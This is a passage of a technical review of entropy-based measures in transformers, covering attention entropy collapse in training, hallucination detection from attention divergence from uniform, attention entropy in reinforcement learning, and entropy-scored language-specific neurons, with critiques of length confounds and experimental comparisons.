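Their remedy limits each update's spectral norm to a small fraction, such as 0.4% or 0.5%, of the norm of the weights it changes. With this limit, five models trained without warmup, whereas the standard versions crashed without it. The five models performed about as well as the standard versions did with warmup. The smaller vision transformer, for example, reached 80.58% accuracy, compared with 80.22% for the standard version. Like the earlier remedy, this one acts on weights, but it does not single out queries and keys.

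Zhai and colleagues describe entropy collapse as a failure in which the attention matrix keeps a high rank, but Qi and colleagues found low rank in the runs that crashed. I give more weight to the later work by Qi and colleagues because they directly compared the attention maps of successful and crashed runs.

### Rank collapse

Low-rank attention maps are related to an older problem called rank collapse, in which the token vectors become more alike from layer to layer. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (Masumura and Taki, 2025) restates a theorem about rank collapse that Dong and colleagues proved in 2021. The theorem applies to a network made only of attention layers and bounds how far the token vectors are from being identical. Ignoring constants, the distance after each layer is at most the cube of the distance before it. If the distance starts at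 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three.

Residual connections, which add each layer's input back to its output, counteract this, as do the feed-forward parts. Masumura and Taki removed the residual connections from a small vision transformer and trained it on images from 100 categories. Accuracy rose from 30.9% with one layer to 40.1% with two, then fell to 17.2% with eight and to 1%, no better than guessing, with twelve. A version that carries attention scores over from layer to layer reached 64.4% with four layers but also failed with twelve.

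Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024), in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*, argue that keeping the eigenvalues of the query–key matrix close together around a nonzero mean can help with both rank collapse and entropy collapse, even though the first seems to call for less uniform attention and the second for more. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. In their analysis, a large sum of eigenvalues helps to prevent rank collapse, while a small sum of their squares helps to prevent entropy collapse. For example, the eigenvalues (1, 1) and (2, 0) have the same sum, but their squares sum to 2 and 4, so the equal pair is better.

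This agrees with Qi and colleagues that an even spectrum is healthier than one with a few dominant directions. But an even spectrum does not guarantee high entropy. If the query–key matrix is a large enough multiple of the identity, its eigenvalues are all equal, yet each token attends almost only to itself when the token vectors have similar lengths (benign collapse).

Bao and colleagues also base part of their argument on an incorrect restatement of the entropy bound. For 1,000 tokens and a norm of 5, their formula gives about 55 nats, but the maximum for a row of that length is 6.91. They describe the bound as rising and then falling as the norm grows, but the original bound only falls. Their experiment, which does not depend on the formula, found that stronger penalties on the query–key matrix in a one-layer language model gave higher attention entropy and better predictions. The penalties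 changed the weights and the entropy together, so this experiment cannot separate their effects either.

### Cause or symptom

Entropy normally falls early in training. *S³* (2026) measured attention entropy in saved versions of Pythia-1.4B, a language model, on the same ten passages of mathematical reasoning. Entropy fell during roughly the first 2% of training steps and hardly changed afterward. Even complete collapse can accompany successful training, since in the simplified model of Varre and colleagues the loss goes to zero as attention collapses.

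The timing of a drop in attention entropy may matter more than its final level. *Learning Less Is More* argues that attention in a language model's upper layers can sharpen too early, before the vectors it works on have become informative, and that this harms training. Slowing the learning of the queries and keys in those layers delays the sharpening. This fits the temperature experiment, where cutting the temperature early did more damage than cutting it late.

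Some recent work still treats low entropy as the main problem. *TQL* (2026) studies transformers that estimate the future reward of an action. Across five environments, attention entropy fell as the models grew and was close to zero in the largest. Larger models did slightly better only in the two environments with the mildest collapse. The paper presents this as evidence that attention collapse is a primary bottleneck, but a correlation across five environments could also come from a third factor, such as growing weights, that affected both entropy and performance.

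Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiments on cause, in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*. They studied crashes caused by low-precision arithmetic, which rounds numbers coarsely to save time and memory. In their main setup, rounding errors inside the attention calculation made GPT-2 collapse in all six runs, and the largest singular value of the query weights grew out of control.

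They then computed the gradients at each step both with the faulty arithmetic and accurately, and used the accurate version for only one part of the model. Accurate gradients for the queries and keys prevented collapse in all eight runs, across four architectures. When only the feed-forward parts received accurate gradients, seven of eight runs collapsed and the other got stuck at a high loss. When Xie and colleagues moved the rounding errors outside the query–key calculation, to the feed-forward or value weights, the query weights still grew uncontrollably and all four runs collapsed. Rescaling the query and key vectors to a fixed size prevented this in all four matching runs.

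A further test removed the part of each update that lay along the three largest singular directions of the query and key weights. The query norm stayed between 11 and 15, and none of four runs collapsed. In the control, which removed an equal amount from other directions, the norm reached between 237 and 491, and two of four runs collapsed within the same number of steps. Growth along the largest singular directions therefore seems to cause the collapse.

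Such growth also makes very sharp attention possible, so low entropy could still be an intermediate step. However, a result from Xie and colleagues suggests that limiting sharpness is not enough. They intervened in failing runs once the attention scores had become large. Capping the scores inside the softmax calculation rescued training only if the cap also reduced the gradients flowing back to the queries and keys. If sharp attention alone were responsible, a cap that left those gradients unchanged should have worked too. Cutting the learning rate tenfold at the same point did not prevent divergence. Xie and colleagues tracked the size of the scores rather than entropy, and they studied only low-precision faults, so the result may not apply to runs that fail because of a high learning rate.

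Some crashes may not involve near-zero entropy. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) describes a failure in which scores grow until many positions in an attention row score close to the maximum. The softmax calculation then loses precision, and the errors build up until training crashes. If a hundred positions were tied for the maximum, the row's entropy would be at least about 4.6 nats, so an alarm set for values near zero would not go off. In the paper's example, the loss began rising slowly at step 70,000 and training crashed at step 110,000.

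Attention entropy is also awkward to monitor in large training runs. FlashAttention, the standard fast method of computing attention, never stores the full matrix of scores, so measuring entropy requires extra computation or changes to the software. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, instead track how the product of the query and key weights changes over a window of steps, and whether the change concentrates in a few directions. In one run with a deliberate rounding fault, this signal departed from normal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise. They did not compare it with attention entropy in that run, so it is unknown how much earlier it gives warning than entropy would.

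## Predicting wrong answers from attention's divergence from uniform

The previous section used attention entropy to judge a whole training run. Several recent papers instead measure attention during a single answer to predict whether that answer is wrong. Language models can hallucinate, or state something false, as fluently as they state something true, and the probabilities they give to their own words are an unreliable warning. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (Van Dijk, 2026) treats a uniform attention row as maximum uncertainty and measures each head's KL divergence from it. The resulting scores predict wrong answers fairly well, but it is much less clear whether they do so by measuring uncertainty, partly because KL divergence from uniform also depends on the length of the text.

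### From attention rows to a score for each answer

At each token of an answer, van Dijk computes every head's KL from uniform (log n minus the entropy, for n visible positions) and averages it over the answer's tokens. This gives one number per head. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers of 24 heads, so each answer becomes a list of 672 numbers. A logistic classifier combines them into a probability that the answer is correct:

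P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−z), with z = b + Σ wₕxₕ

Here xₕ is the average divergence of head h. Training on answers labelled as correct or wrong sets the weights wₕ and the constant b. It also penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the classifier uses only some of the heads.

The main measure of success is again AUROC, here the share of pairs of a correct and a wrong answer in which the correct one scores higher. For example, if three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value below 0.5 means the wrong answer scores higher in most pairs, and reversing the ranking gives an AUROC of one minus that value.

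The study covers three models and four sets of questions. It uses the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, where the model replies with a single letter. TriviaQA has open trivia questions, HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several supplied passages, and GSM8K has school-level maths problems.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
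| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

All of these are well above chance. On TriviaQA, the paper reports the same AUROC, accuracy, calibration error and standard deviations for Llama and Mistral, so one set may be a copying error. A classifier that ranks answers well can still give inaccurate probabilities. On TruthfulQA, the classifier's probabilities were off by 20 to 22 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 on TriviaQA.

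Van Dijk also computed the scores over different parts of the text, using Llama on TriviaQA. Answer tokens alone gave an AUROC of 0.871, prompt tokens alone 0.767, and both together 0.822. The prompt-only score uses attention from before the model has written anything. Van Dijk suggests that ambiguous prompts may be responsible for it. Another, simpler possibility is that attention differs on questions about obscure things, as Brzezinka found for famous and invented athletes. In that case, the classifier is partly detecting hard questions rather than failures while answering them.

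A further set of tests removed heads from the classifier's input. The AUROC with all heads was 0.858 in this comparison.

- Without the 50 heads with the largest weights: 0.872.
- Without the early third of the layers: 0.849.
- Without the middle third: 0.844.
- Without the late third: 0.862.
- With each head's maximum over the answer in place of its average: 0.795.

Many heads evidently carry overlapping information, since the classifier does just as well without its top 50. The paper's claim that the signal is concentrated in the middle layers has weaker support, because removing those layers lowers the classifier's score by only 0.014. In Qwen, the classifier also selected as many heads from the last third of the layers as from the middle third. None of these tests changed the language model, so they show which inputs the classifier can do without but not which heads contribute to a wrong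 answer.

### Does spread-out attention mean the model is unsure?

Van Dijk took the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of each answer's divergence from uniform attention. Wrong answers had higher values than correct ones at all three, and the gap was widest at the 99th percentile. If uniform attention meant maximum uncertainty, wrong answers should instead tend to be closer to uniform.

The paper's explanation is that concentrated attention reflects confidence, which can be misplaced. On this account, a model that attends strongly to misleading tokens is confidently wrong, while one that lacks the relevant knowledge spreads its attention because no tokens stand out as relevant. That is possible, but it abandons most of the original idea. Errors can now come with either high or low divergence, so neither finding would count against the theory.

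The AUROC values don't show whether attention is more concentrated for correct answers or for wrong ones, because the classifier learns a separate positive or negative weight for each head. It could reach an AUROC of 0.9 equally well if correct answers had more concentrated attention in every head, less in every head, or more in some and less in others. Publishing the signs of the weights would be an easy first step toward settling this. A logistic classifier also can't represent a head in which both very high and very low divergence indicate a wrong answer, since raising that head's divergence always moves the classifier's output in the same direction.

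Van Dijk takes the maximum's poor score as evidence that the signal comes from consistent patterns rather than a few spikes, but concludes from the percentiles that extreme events drive the difference. These conclusions are also in some tension. Both could be right, since the two analyses summarise the divergences differently, but Van Dijk does not reconcile them.

Testing the "misleading tokens" explanation directly would require checking where the concentrated attention goes. KL from uniform cannot show this, because it is the same whether the weight is on the right name, a misleading name or the first token of the text. A very high divergence may not reflect confidence if it comes from heads that attend to the first token because they have little to add to the output.

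Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) give some reason to take this alternative seriously in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*. They looked for heads whose attention differs most between answers that the supplied text supports and answers that it does not. In those heads, unsupported answers often came with strong attention to the first token. Many of the heads were among the model's strongest copying heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the current pattern, or to the first token if there is none. For such a head, attention concentrated on the first token would mean that there was nothing to copy, which is nearly the opposite of confidence. Attention to the first token probably explains only part of the difference between supported and unsupported answers, because classifiers that used only this feature reached an AUROC of just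 0.61 to 0.65.

Van Dijk also reports that extreme divergence falls mostly on factual words. In a sample of 1,445 words from TriviaQA answers, named entities made up 73% of the words above the 99th percentile, but they also made up 67% (961 words) of the whole sample. The top 1% is only about 15 words, so the difference is about one word. The finding that named entities have a higher average divergence than other content words is more useful, although it applies to both correct and wrong answers.

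Spread-out attention is a better sign of a wrong answer when the model has a passage to read. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) measured attention entropy at the last token on HaluEval-QA, where each question comes with relevant background text. In the first block, hallucinated answers had higher entropy, with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941 depending on the model. The paper's explanation is that attention settles on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer. The effect did not hold on datasets without such a passage. High attention entropy may therefore be a reasonable sign of uncertainty when a model searches a text for evidence, but a poor sign when it answers from memory.

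### Comparisons with other detectors

Van Dijk compares the method with published results rather than running the other detectors on the same answers. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, van Dijk reports 0.78, compared with 0.71 for the method of Bazarova and colleagues, which treats one minus the attention weight as a distance and measures how far the answer's tokens are from the prompt. Van Dijk describes the model as the same but used version 0.2, while Bazarova and colleagues used version 0.1. The new classifier also had about 1,600 labelled answers for training (80% of 2,000 questions), while the earlier method needs only about 100 to choose its heads. The standard deviation of the 0.71 was 0.08, so a gap of 0.07 would not be decisive even if the conditions had matched.

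The comparison on TruthfulQA is even harder to interpret. Van Dijk compares 0.906 for Llama-3.2-3B with 0.829 from *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025). In that earlier study, the model wrote out its answers and another language model judged them, whereas van Dijk asked for a letter. Predicting whether a letter is right is a different task from predicting whether a written answer is true. At least one version of the earlier paper also gives 0.787 for this model and 0.829 for a larger one. On TriviaQA, where both studies used written answers, the two methods score almost the same, at 0.835 and 0.836.

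In a closer comparison with van Dijk's method, Bazarova's paper also trained sparse classifiers on the attention entropy of every head, which is the same method without the log n. With Mistral-7B, these classifiers scored 0.75 and 0.77 on two question-answering datasets. With Llama-2-7B, they scored 0.68 on one and 0.38 on the other, which is worse than guessing. Classifiers trained on the distance measure scored between 0.75 and 0.98 in the same four tests. The entropy scores suggest that van Dijk's strong results may not hold everywhere, but they are not a failed replication, because the datasets and models differ.

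The selected heads also differ considerably between datasets. Of the 32 Llama heads that van Dijk lists, only three appear for more than one dataset. The most widely shared head in any model is in Mistral's last layer and appears for three of the four datasets. This does not prove that different heads matter for different tasks, because when several heads carry nearly the same information, a sparse classifier keeps one more or less arbitrarily, and a small change in the data can change which one.

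Van Dijk leaves for future work the more important question of whether a classifier trained on one dataset works on another. Binkowski and colleagues tested this with several attention-based classifiers. Performance fell on new datasets, sometimes to near chance, and every classifier transferred poorly to and from TruthfulQA.

Van Dijk says that the study does not establish a causal link. A causal test would change the attention, for example by sharpening or flattening particular heads during an answer, and check whether the model makes more or fewer mistakes. Without such a test, the paper's suggestion to penalise extreme divergence in training seems premature. If the divergence is only a by-product of the model lacking the information needed to answer, training could reduce it without making the model's answers more accurate.

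### Why the length of the text matters

KL from uniform includes a log n term, where n is the number of visible positions, so this term grows with every token the model writes. A head that always spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens has a divergence of 1.61 nats when 50 positions are visible and 3.91 when 500 are. The divergence stays constant only if the effective number of tokens the head attends to grows in proportion to the length of the text.

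This gives the classifier information about length. Let L be the average of log n over the answer's tokens, and let Hₕ be the average entropy of head h. Then xₕ = L − Hₕ, and L is the same for every head. Substituting this into the formula for z gives

z = b + L Σ wₕ − Σ wₕHₕ

The classifier therefore uses the entropies and a length term, L, whose influence depends on the sum of the weights. If the weights sum to zero, L drops out, but Van Dijk does not report the sum. Even a sum of zero would not remove every effect of length, because the entropies usually change as the text grows.

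With a 30-token prompt, L is 3.50 for a five-token answer and 3.82 for a 32-token answer, the maximum length on TriviaQA. A head whose effective number stays the same would therefore have 0.32 nats more divergence in the longer answer.

Averaging raw entropy over a whole text causes a related problem. Under uniform attention, the row with n visible positions has an entropy of log n. The average over a text of T tokens is

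(log 1 + log 2 + … + log T)/T = log(T!)/T ≈ log T − 1

For 1,000 tokens, perfectly uniform causal attention has an average row entropy of 5.91 nats, while the last row has 6.91. Dividing the average by log 1,000 would give a score of 0.86, which an analyst might mistake for slight concentration. This can be avoided by dividing each row's entropy by its own log n before averaging, where n is the number of tokens the row can attend to.

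Van Dijk checked whether simpler properties could predict correctness on TriviaQA with Llama. The AUROC was 0.36 for the length of the generated answer, 0.44 for prompt length, 0.48 for the number of digits and 0.54 for whether the answer ended in punctuation. The paper describes such values as close to chance or weakly reversed, but 0.36 is as informative as 0.64 because a classifier can reverse the ranking. Longer answers were more often wrong. Answer length alone cannot account for an AUROC of 0.835, but it could account for part of it.

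A second check shuffled the labels and got 0.50, which makes it unlikely that the labels had leaked into the inputs. This check does not test for an effect of length, because shuffling removes the connection between length and correctness along with every other one.

Length may confound the results more on the other datasets than on TriviaQA. On GSM8K, the model had to finish within 256 tokens, and a solution cut off before its final number would usually count as wrong. This limit would link length to correctness, which might help explain Qwen's 0.945. On TruthfulQA, the number of options varies between questions. More options make the prompt longer and a lucky guess less likely, so log n could predict mistakes even when every answer is one letter. Reporting the AUROC of length for each dataset would show how serious this problem is.

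Length could even explain the finding about extremes. The maximum divergence is log n, which increases with length, and wrong answers on TriviaQA tended to be longer, so their divergence could reach higher values.

Other work on hallucination has had the same difficulty. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that response length often detects hallucinations as well as or better than more sophisticated methods, and that hallucinated responses tend to be longer, including on HaluEval. More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used raw attention entropy to predict failures on maths problems. Their attention features reached an AUROC of between 0.66 and 0.70, adding up to 0.076 to that of measures based on the model's output. A high maximum entropy predicted failure, which they read as a breakdown of focus. But raw entropy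 can also reach a higher maximum in a longer solution because more positions are visible by the end. The average entropy had a weight of the opposite sign, and since the average and the maximum are likely to be correlated, neither weight is very informative on its own.

A better check would account for wrong answers often being longer, which makes even a score that tracks only correctness correlate with length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) removed the effect of correctness from both length and its own score, which is based on the first token of the answer, and then computed the correlation between what was left. For Llama, the correlation on the PopQA dataset shrank from −0.16 to −0.02, so correctness explained nearly all of it. On TriviaQA, it shrank only from −0.23 to −0.18. The same calculation would be easy to run on attention divergence. A more direct test would compare a classifier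 that uses only length with one that uses length and normalised entropies.

### Four versions of entropy in reinforcement learning

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* contains the most thorough comparison of ways to handle length, though it is about training rather than wrong answers. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems by reinforcement learning. The model generated eight solutions to each problem, and a program rewarded the correct ones. Every token in a solution receives the same reward, although some presumably matter more than others. Li and colleagues examined whether attention entropy can identify the tokens that matter more.

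For each token, Li and colleagues averaged the attention rows of all heads in layer 20 and computed the normalised entropy of the average row. They called the lowest 20% of tokens in each solution anchors and the highest 20% explorers. Because they averaged the heads first, an explorer may be a token whose heads each attend narrowly, but to different places. They then trained the model on one group of tokens at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of problems and separately for AIME, the hardest set.

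| Tokens used in training | Average of four sets | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34.39 | 5.83 |
| Random 20% | 33.70 | 8.12 |
| Anchors | 31.72 | 5.60 |
| Explorers, all eight runs | 22.10 | 4.62 |
| Explorers, three runs that did not collapse | 35.80 | 12.31 |
| Highest 20% by output entropy | 34.35 | 1.84 |

Training on anchors was stable but did worse than training on random tokens, so low attention entropy does not identify especially valuable tokens. Training on explorers collapsed in five of eight runs, often into very short answers. Li and colleagues see the AIME result of the other three runs as a sign that explorers carry useful information about hard problems. This is weak evidence, because it leaves out the failed runs and because the advantage over training on all tokens amounts to about two of the 30 problems in a year's AIME.

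The difference in stability is better supported, because it survived several controls. Position does not explain it, since training on only the first 20% of each solution almost completely failed, and training on the last 20% did clearly worse than training on everything. The size of each token's contribution to the loss does not explain it either, since the model learned almost nothing from tokens with small contributions but a good deal from anchors. Dividing the loss by the number of all tokens instead of the selected ones made the updates about five times smaller. Training on explorers then produced too little learning instead of becoming erratic, and training on anchors remained stable.

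Output entropy gave nearly the reverse pattern. Training on tokens where the next word was uncertain was useful, while training on tokens where it was predictable led to collapse. Like the weak negative correlation reported earlier, this is evidence against equating spread-out attention with uncertainty. Words such as "Maybe" and "Wait" often had an uncertain prediction but concentrated attention, while "divide" and "minus" were often predictable but drew on many earlier positions.

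Li and colleagues also tried a method that trains on all tokens but gives more weight to anchors at first and to explorers later. The average rose from 34.39 to 37.15, and computing the entropy from layer 8 or layer 31 gave similar gains. Reversing the order still gave 36.85, so the order matters little for the average, although the AIME score fell from 9.75 to 3.78. They do not report a run with the same weights shuffled among the tokens, which would show how much of the gain depends on attention entropy.

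To test the measure itself, they repeated their analysis of attention patterns with other versions of entropy:

- Raw entropy, without the division by log n.
- Top-k entropy, which keeps only the largest weights (256 in one analysis) and rescales them to sum to one.
- Fixed-position entropy, which keeps only the first 256 positions and rescales in the same way.

Explorers had higher entropy than anchors throughout training under every version of entropy. For raw, normalised and top-k entropy, Li and colleagues also counted the positions needed to reach a given share of the attention, and anchors always needed fewer. This is reassuring but not surprising, because low entropy means roughly that attention is concentrated on few positions. Fixed-position entropy keeps n from growing, but late in a long solution it covers only the prompt and the earliest steps.

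With raw entropy, explorers attended much farther back than anchors, but with normalised entropy, anchors attended slightly farther back. Restricting the raw-entropy comparison to the first 512 tokens of each solution shrank the gap considerably, which suggests that length is a cause. Raw entropy tends to be higher for late tokens, which have more distant positions to attend to, so late tokens are more likely to count as explorers. Normalising may overcorrect by making attention appear to sharpen as the text grows, so that late tokens are more likely to count as anchors. Li and colleagues sensibly conclude that attention entropy measures how many positions a token draws on, not how far away they are. Their training experiments used only normalised entropy, so it is unknown whether anchors and explorers chosen by raw entropy would behave the same way.

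## Language-specific neurons found by entropy

The distributions so far have mostly been over token positions. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the entropy of a neuron's firing frequencies across languages to find neurons that a language model needs for one language more than for others. Switching these neurons off harms the model's performance in that language most, so the score does identify neurons that matter for it. But the score ignores how active a neuron is overall, and it treats every activation below zero as inactive, which hides many of the neurons that matter for English.

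### How the score works

Tang and colleagues call their score language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language through a model and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. LAPE is the entropy of a neuron's firing frequencies across languages, rescaled to sum to one. With seven languages, it ranges from 0 to log 7, or 1.946 nats.

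A hypothetical neuron fires on 72% of Japanese tokens, 4% of Chinese tokens and 0.8% of tokens in each of English, French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian.

- Sum of the frequencies: 0.72 + 0.04 + 5 × 0.008 = 0.80.
- Rescaled distribution: 0.90 for Japanese, 0.05 for Chinese and 0.01 for each of the others.
- Entropy: 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.230 = 0.475 nats.
- Effective number: e^0.475 = 1.61 languages.

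The uniform distribution corresponds to a neuron that fires equally often in all seven languages. It is a reasonable reference because the neuron's frequency in each language is a share of that language's tokens. If most neurons fired more often in some languages than in others, a base rate would be a better reference.

The score also depends on which languages the analyst includes. A neuron that fires equally often in French and Spanish, and never in the other five, has an entropy of 0.693. If the analyst left out French, the same neuron would score 0 and look perfectly specific to Spanish.

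### Overall activity drops out

Dividing by the sum removes the neuron's overall level of activity. The first neuron in this table is the one from the example.

| Neuron | Firing in Japanese | Firing in other languages | Entropy (nats) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 72% | 4% in Chinese, 0.8% in each other | 0.475 | 1.61 |
| Rare | 0.072% | 0.004% in Chinese, 0.0008% in each other | 0.475 | 1.61 |
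| Almost silent | one token in 100 million | never | 0 | 1 |
| Always busy | 90% | 45% in each | 1.906 | 6.73 |

The frequent and rare neurons get the same score, although the frequent one fires a thousand times as often. The almost silent neuron gets the best possible score from a single token. Rarely active neurons can also score well by chance, since a neuron that fires only three times in the whole experiment can't score above log 3, or 1.099, whichever languages those tokens come from.

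Tang and colleagues fix this with an activity threshold. A neuron qualifies only if its firing frequency in at least one language is above the 95th percentile of all firing frequencies in the model. In LLaMA-2 70B, the largest model they tested, the threshold was 0.515, so the frequent neuron would pass and the rare and almost silent ones would not. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) gives the order of the steps, which is to remove neurons that fail the threshold and then select those with the lowest entropy from the rest.

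The 0.515 threshold excludes some neurons that respond to only one language. A neuron that fired on half of all Japanese tokens and on nothing else would fall just below it, and a neuron for one common Japanese word ending would fall far below it. The method therefore finds only neurons that are active on most of a language's tokens, a narrower group than "language-specific" suggests.

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, put overall activity back into the score by subtracting λ times the neuron's highest firing frequency from its entropy, where λ is a constant set separately for each model. With λ = 0.341, for example, the frequent neuron's score falls from 0.475 to 0.229, while the rare neuron's hardly changes. The almost silent neuron still has the lowest score, about 0, so the subtraction alone does not exclude it. Zhang and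 colleagues also count the languages in which a neuron's frequency exceeds a threshold. They call a neuron language-specific if the count is one, language-related if it is several but not all, and general if it is all. The almost silent neuron has a count of zero, so it is excluded.

### Switching the neurons off

Tang and colleagues tested the selected neurons by setting their activations to zero. LLaMA-2 70B has 2.29 million neurons, so the 1% with the lowest entropy amounted to about 23,000. The model answered open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

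| Language | Unaltered model | Random neurons off | Language's own neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 |

Switching off a language's own neurons lowered its score by 1.39 points on average, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter. They are less specific than the name implies, though, because switching off another language's neurons still lowered a language's score by 0.63 points on average. For example, the French score fell to 2.57 without the Spanish neurons, almost as low as without the French ones.

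Some of this spillover follows from the selection rule. A selected neuron belongs to every language in which it passes the activity threshold. The counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so the average selected neuron belongs to about one and a half languages. Chinese and Japanese share roughly a quarter of their selected neurons.

Adjusting these neurons can also change which language the model uses. LLaMA-2 70B often replied in the wrong language, and only 40% of its replies to Indonesian questions were in Indonesian. Raising the activations of the Indonesian neurons to their average on Indonesian text increased this to 99%, with no loss in the quality scores.

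It is less certain that such changes help a model perform tasks. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) reports no meaningful improvement on tasks in other languages, whether by changing the neurons' activations or retraining the neurons, and choosing them with LAPE worked no better than choosing them with another method. Gurgurov and colleagues, who add to the activations instead of replacing them, found modest gains on some tasks. Both results are compatible with the neurons helping to determine the output language but contributing little to solving the problem.

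### Mean activation in place of firing frequency

Tang and colleagues also tried a variant of LAPE that replaces each firing frequency with the neuron's mean activation in that language. The neurons it selected were less language-specific. For instance, switching off its Indonesian neurons clearly harmed the model's predictions of Spanish text, while switching off those selected by LAPE hardly affected them.

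A likely reason is that a few large values can dominate a mean. A neuron that reaches 50 on 1% of tokens has the same mean as one that reaches 1 on half of them, if both are otherwise zero. Names or symbols that are common in one language's sample could therefore make a neuron look specific to that language. Means can also be negative, and then dividing by their sum doesn't give a valid distribution.

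Firing frequency avoids both problems by ignoring the size of activations, but it depends heavily on the definition of "active", as *Neural FOXP2* (2026) points out. Zero is a natural threshold for ReLU, but many current models use the smoother SiLU, whose output can fall to about −0.28. A SiLU neuron with a negative output still affects the next layer, and the size of that output can vary with the language.

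### The missing English neurons

In LLaMA-2 70B, LAPE found 836 neurons for English, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer dedicated neurons because it makes up about 90% of the model's training data. Their counts for another model, BLOOM, partly support this explanation. English, with 34% of the training data, has about 450 neurons, and Indonesian, with 1.4%, has about 2,800. But Vietnamese, with 3%, has about 550, fewer than French, which has about 680 neurons and 14% of the data.

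*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) offers another explanation: LAPE misses most English neurons because their activations on English text tend to be negative. More generally, the paper describes four ways a neuron can distinguish one language from the rest.

- Its activation is positive in that language and negative in the others.
- It is negative in that language and positive in the others.
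- It is positive in all languages, but larger or smaller in one.
- It is negative in all languages, but at a different level in one.

LAPE detects only the first pattern reliably. In the second, a neuron might fire equally often in six languages and never in English. Its entropy would be log 6, or 1.79, 92% of the maximum. Low entropy can reveal a language in which a neuron is unusually active, but hardly ever one in which it is unusually quiet. In the third and fourth patterns, the firing frequencies may be identical in all languages.

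### Comparing whole distributions

The new method compares the full distributions of a neuron's activation values. For each pair of languages, it computes the overlap, the area that lies under both distribution curves:

overlap(p, q) = ∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv

The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are the same and 0 if they share no values. The method then divides the languages into two groups to minimize the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other. It selects the neuron if that largest overlap is below a threshold, which was about 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B. Two bell curves of equal width overlap this little when their centres are at least 1.7 standard deviations apart. The neuron is considered specific to the languages in the smaller group.

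The paper also changes the test by replacing a neuron's activation with its mean over the other languages instead of setting it to zero. The damage is the increase in the model's loss, in nats per token, on text in the neuron's own language. The table gives results for both tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Language | LAPE neurons | Overlap neurons | Damage when set to zero: LAPE, overlap | Damage when replaced by mean: LAPE, overlap |
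|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 188 | 0.004, 0.011 | 0.004, 1.466 |
| French | 822 | 780 | 0.121, 0.297 | 0.141, 1.208 |
| Japanese | 871 | 247 | 1.724, 0.834 | 2.169, 1.596 |
| Chinese | 715 | 27 | 0.280, 0.006 | 0.332, 0.009 |
| All seven (total neurons, average damage) | 4,587 | 2,972 | 0.41, 0.37 | 0.57, 1.20 |

When activations were replaced by the mean, the overlap neurons did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron as the LAPE neurons, averaged over the seven languages. When they were set to zero instead, the ratio was only about 2.4. Roughly half of the 4.9-fold advantage therefore depends on a test designed to suit the new method. This does not make the test unfair, because zero can be an ordinary value for a neuron, and setting such a neuron to zero removes very little.

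English shows this most clearly. Changing LAPE's 61 English neurons has almost no effect in either test. Setting the 188 overlap neurons to zero also appears to have little effect, but replacing them raises the loss by 1.47 nats, which means the typical probability of the correct next token falls to less than a quarter of its original value. On English text, 70% of these neurons have a negative mean. Their English values lie within about half a standard deviation of zero, whereas the mean for other languages is about one and a half standard deviations away.

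In a control experiment, shifting random neurons by the same number of standard deviations did about 1% as much damage, so a large shift is not harmful in itself. The experiment did not apply equally large shifts to the LAPE neurons, which would have compared the two methods more directly.

The English neurons also seem to have different functions. In the paper's experiments, steering the model from other languages into English with LAPE's 61 neurons succeeded 97% of the time, though the model tends to produce English anyway. Steering from English into other languages succeeded 1% of the time with those neurons, compared with 75% for the English neurons with negative means.

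Chinese is the exception, with only 27 neurons of its own. Most of the neurons that distinguish Chinese group it with Japanese or other languages. Replacing the 232 neurons that set Chinese and Japanese apart from the other five raised the loss by 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese.

Low entropy is still informative. The 989 neurons that both methods selected had the most specific effects, with damage to their own language about 200 times the damage to other languages. For the 3,598 neurons that only LAPE selected, the ratio was about 5.

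### The choice of divergence hardly matters here

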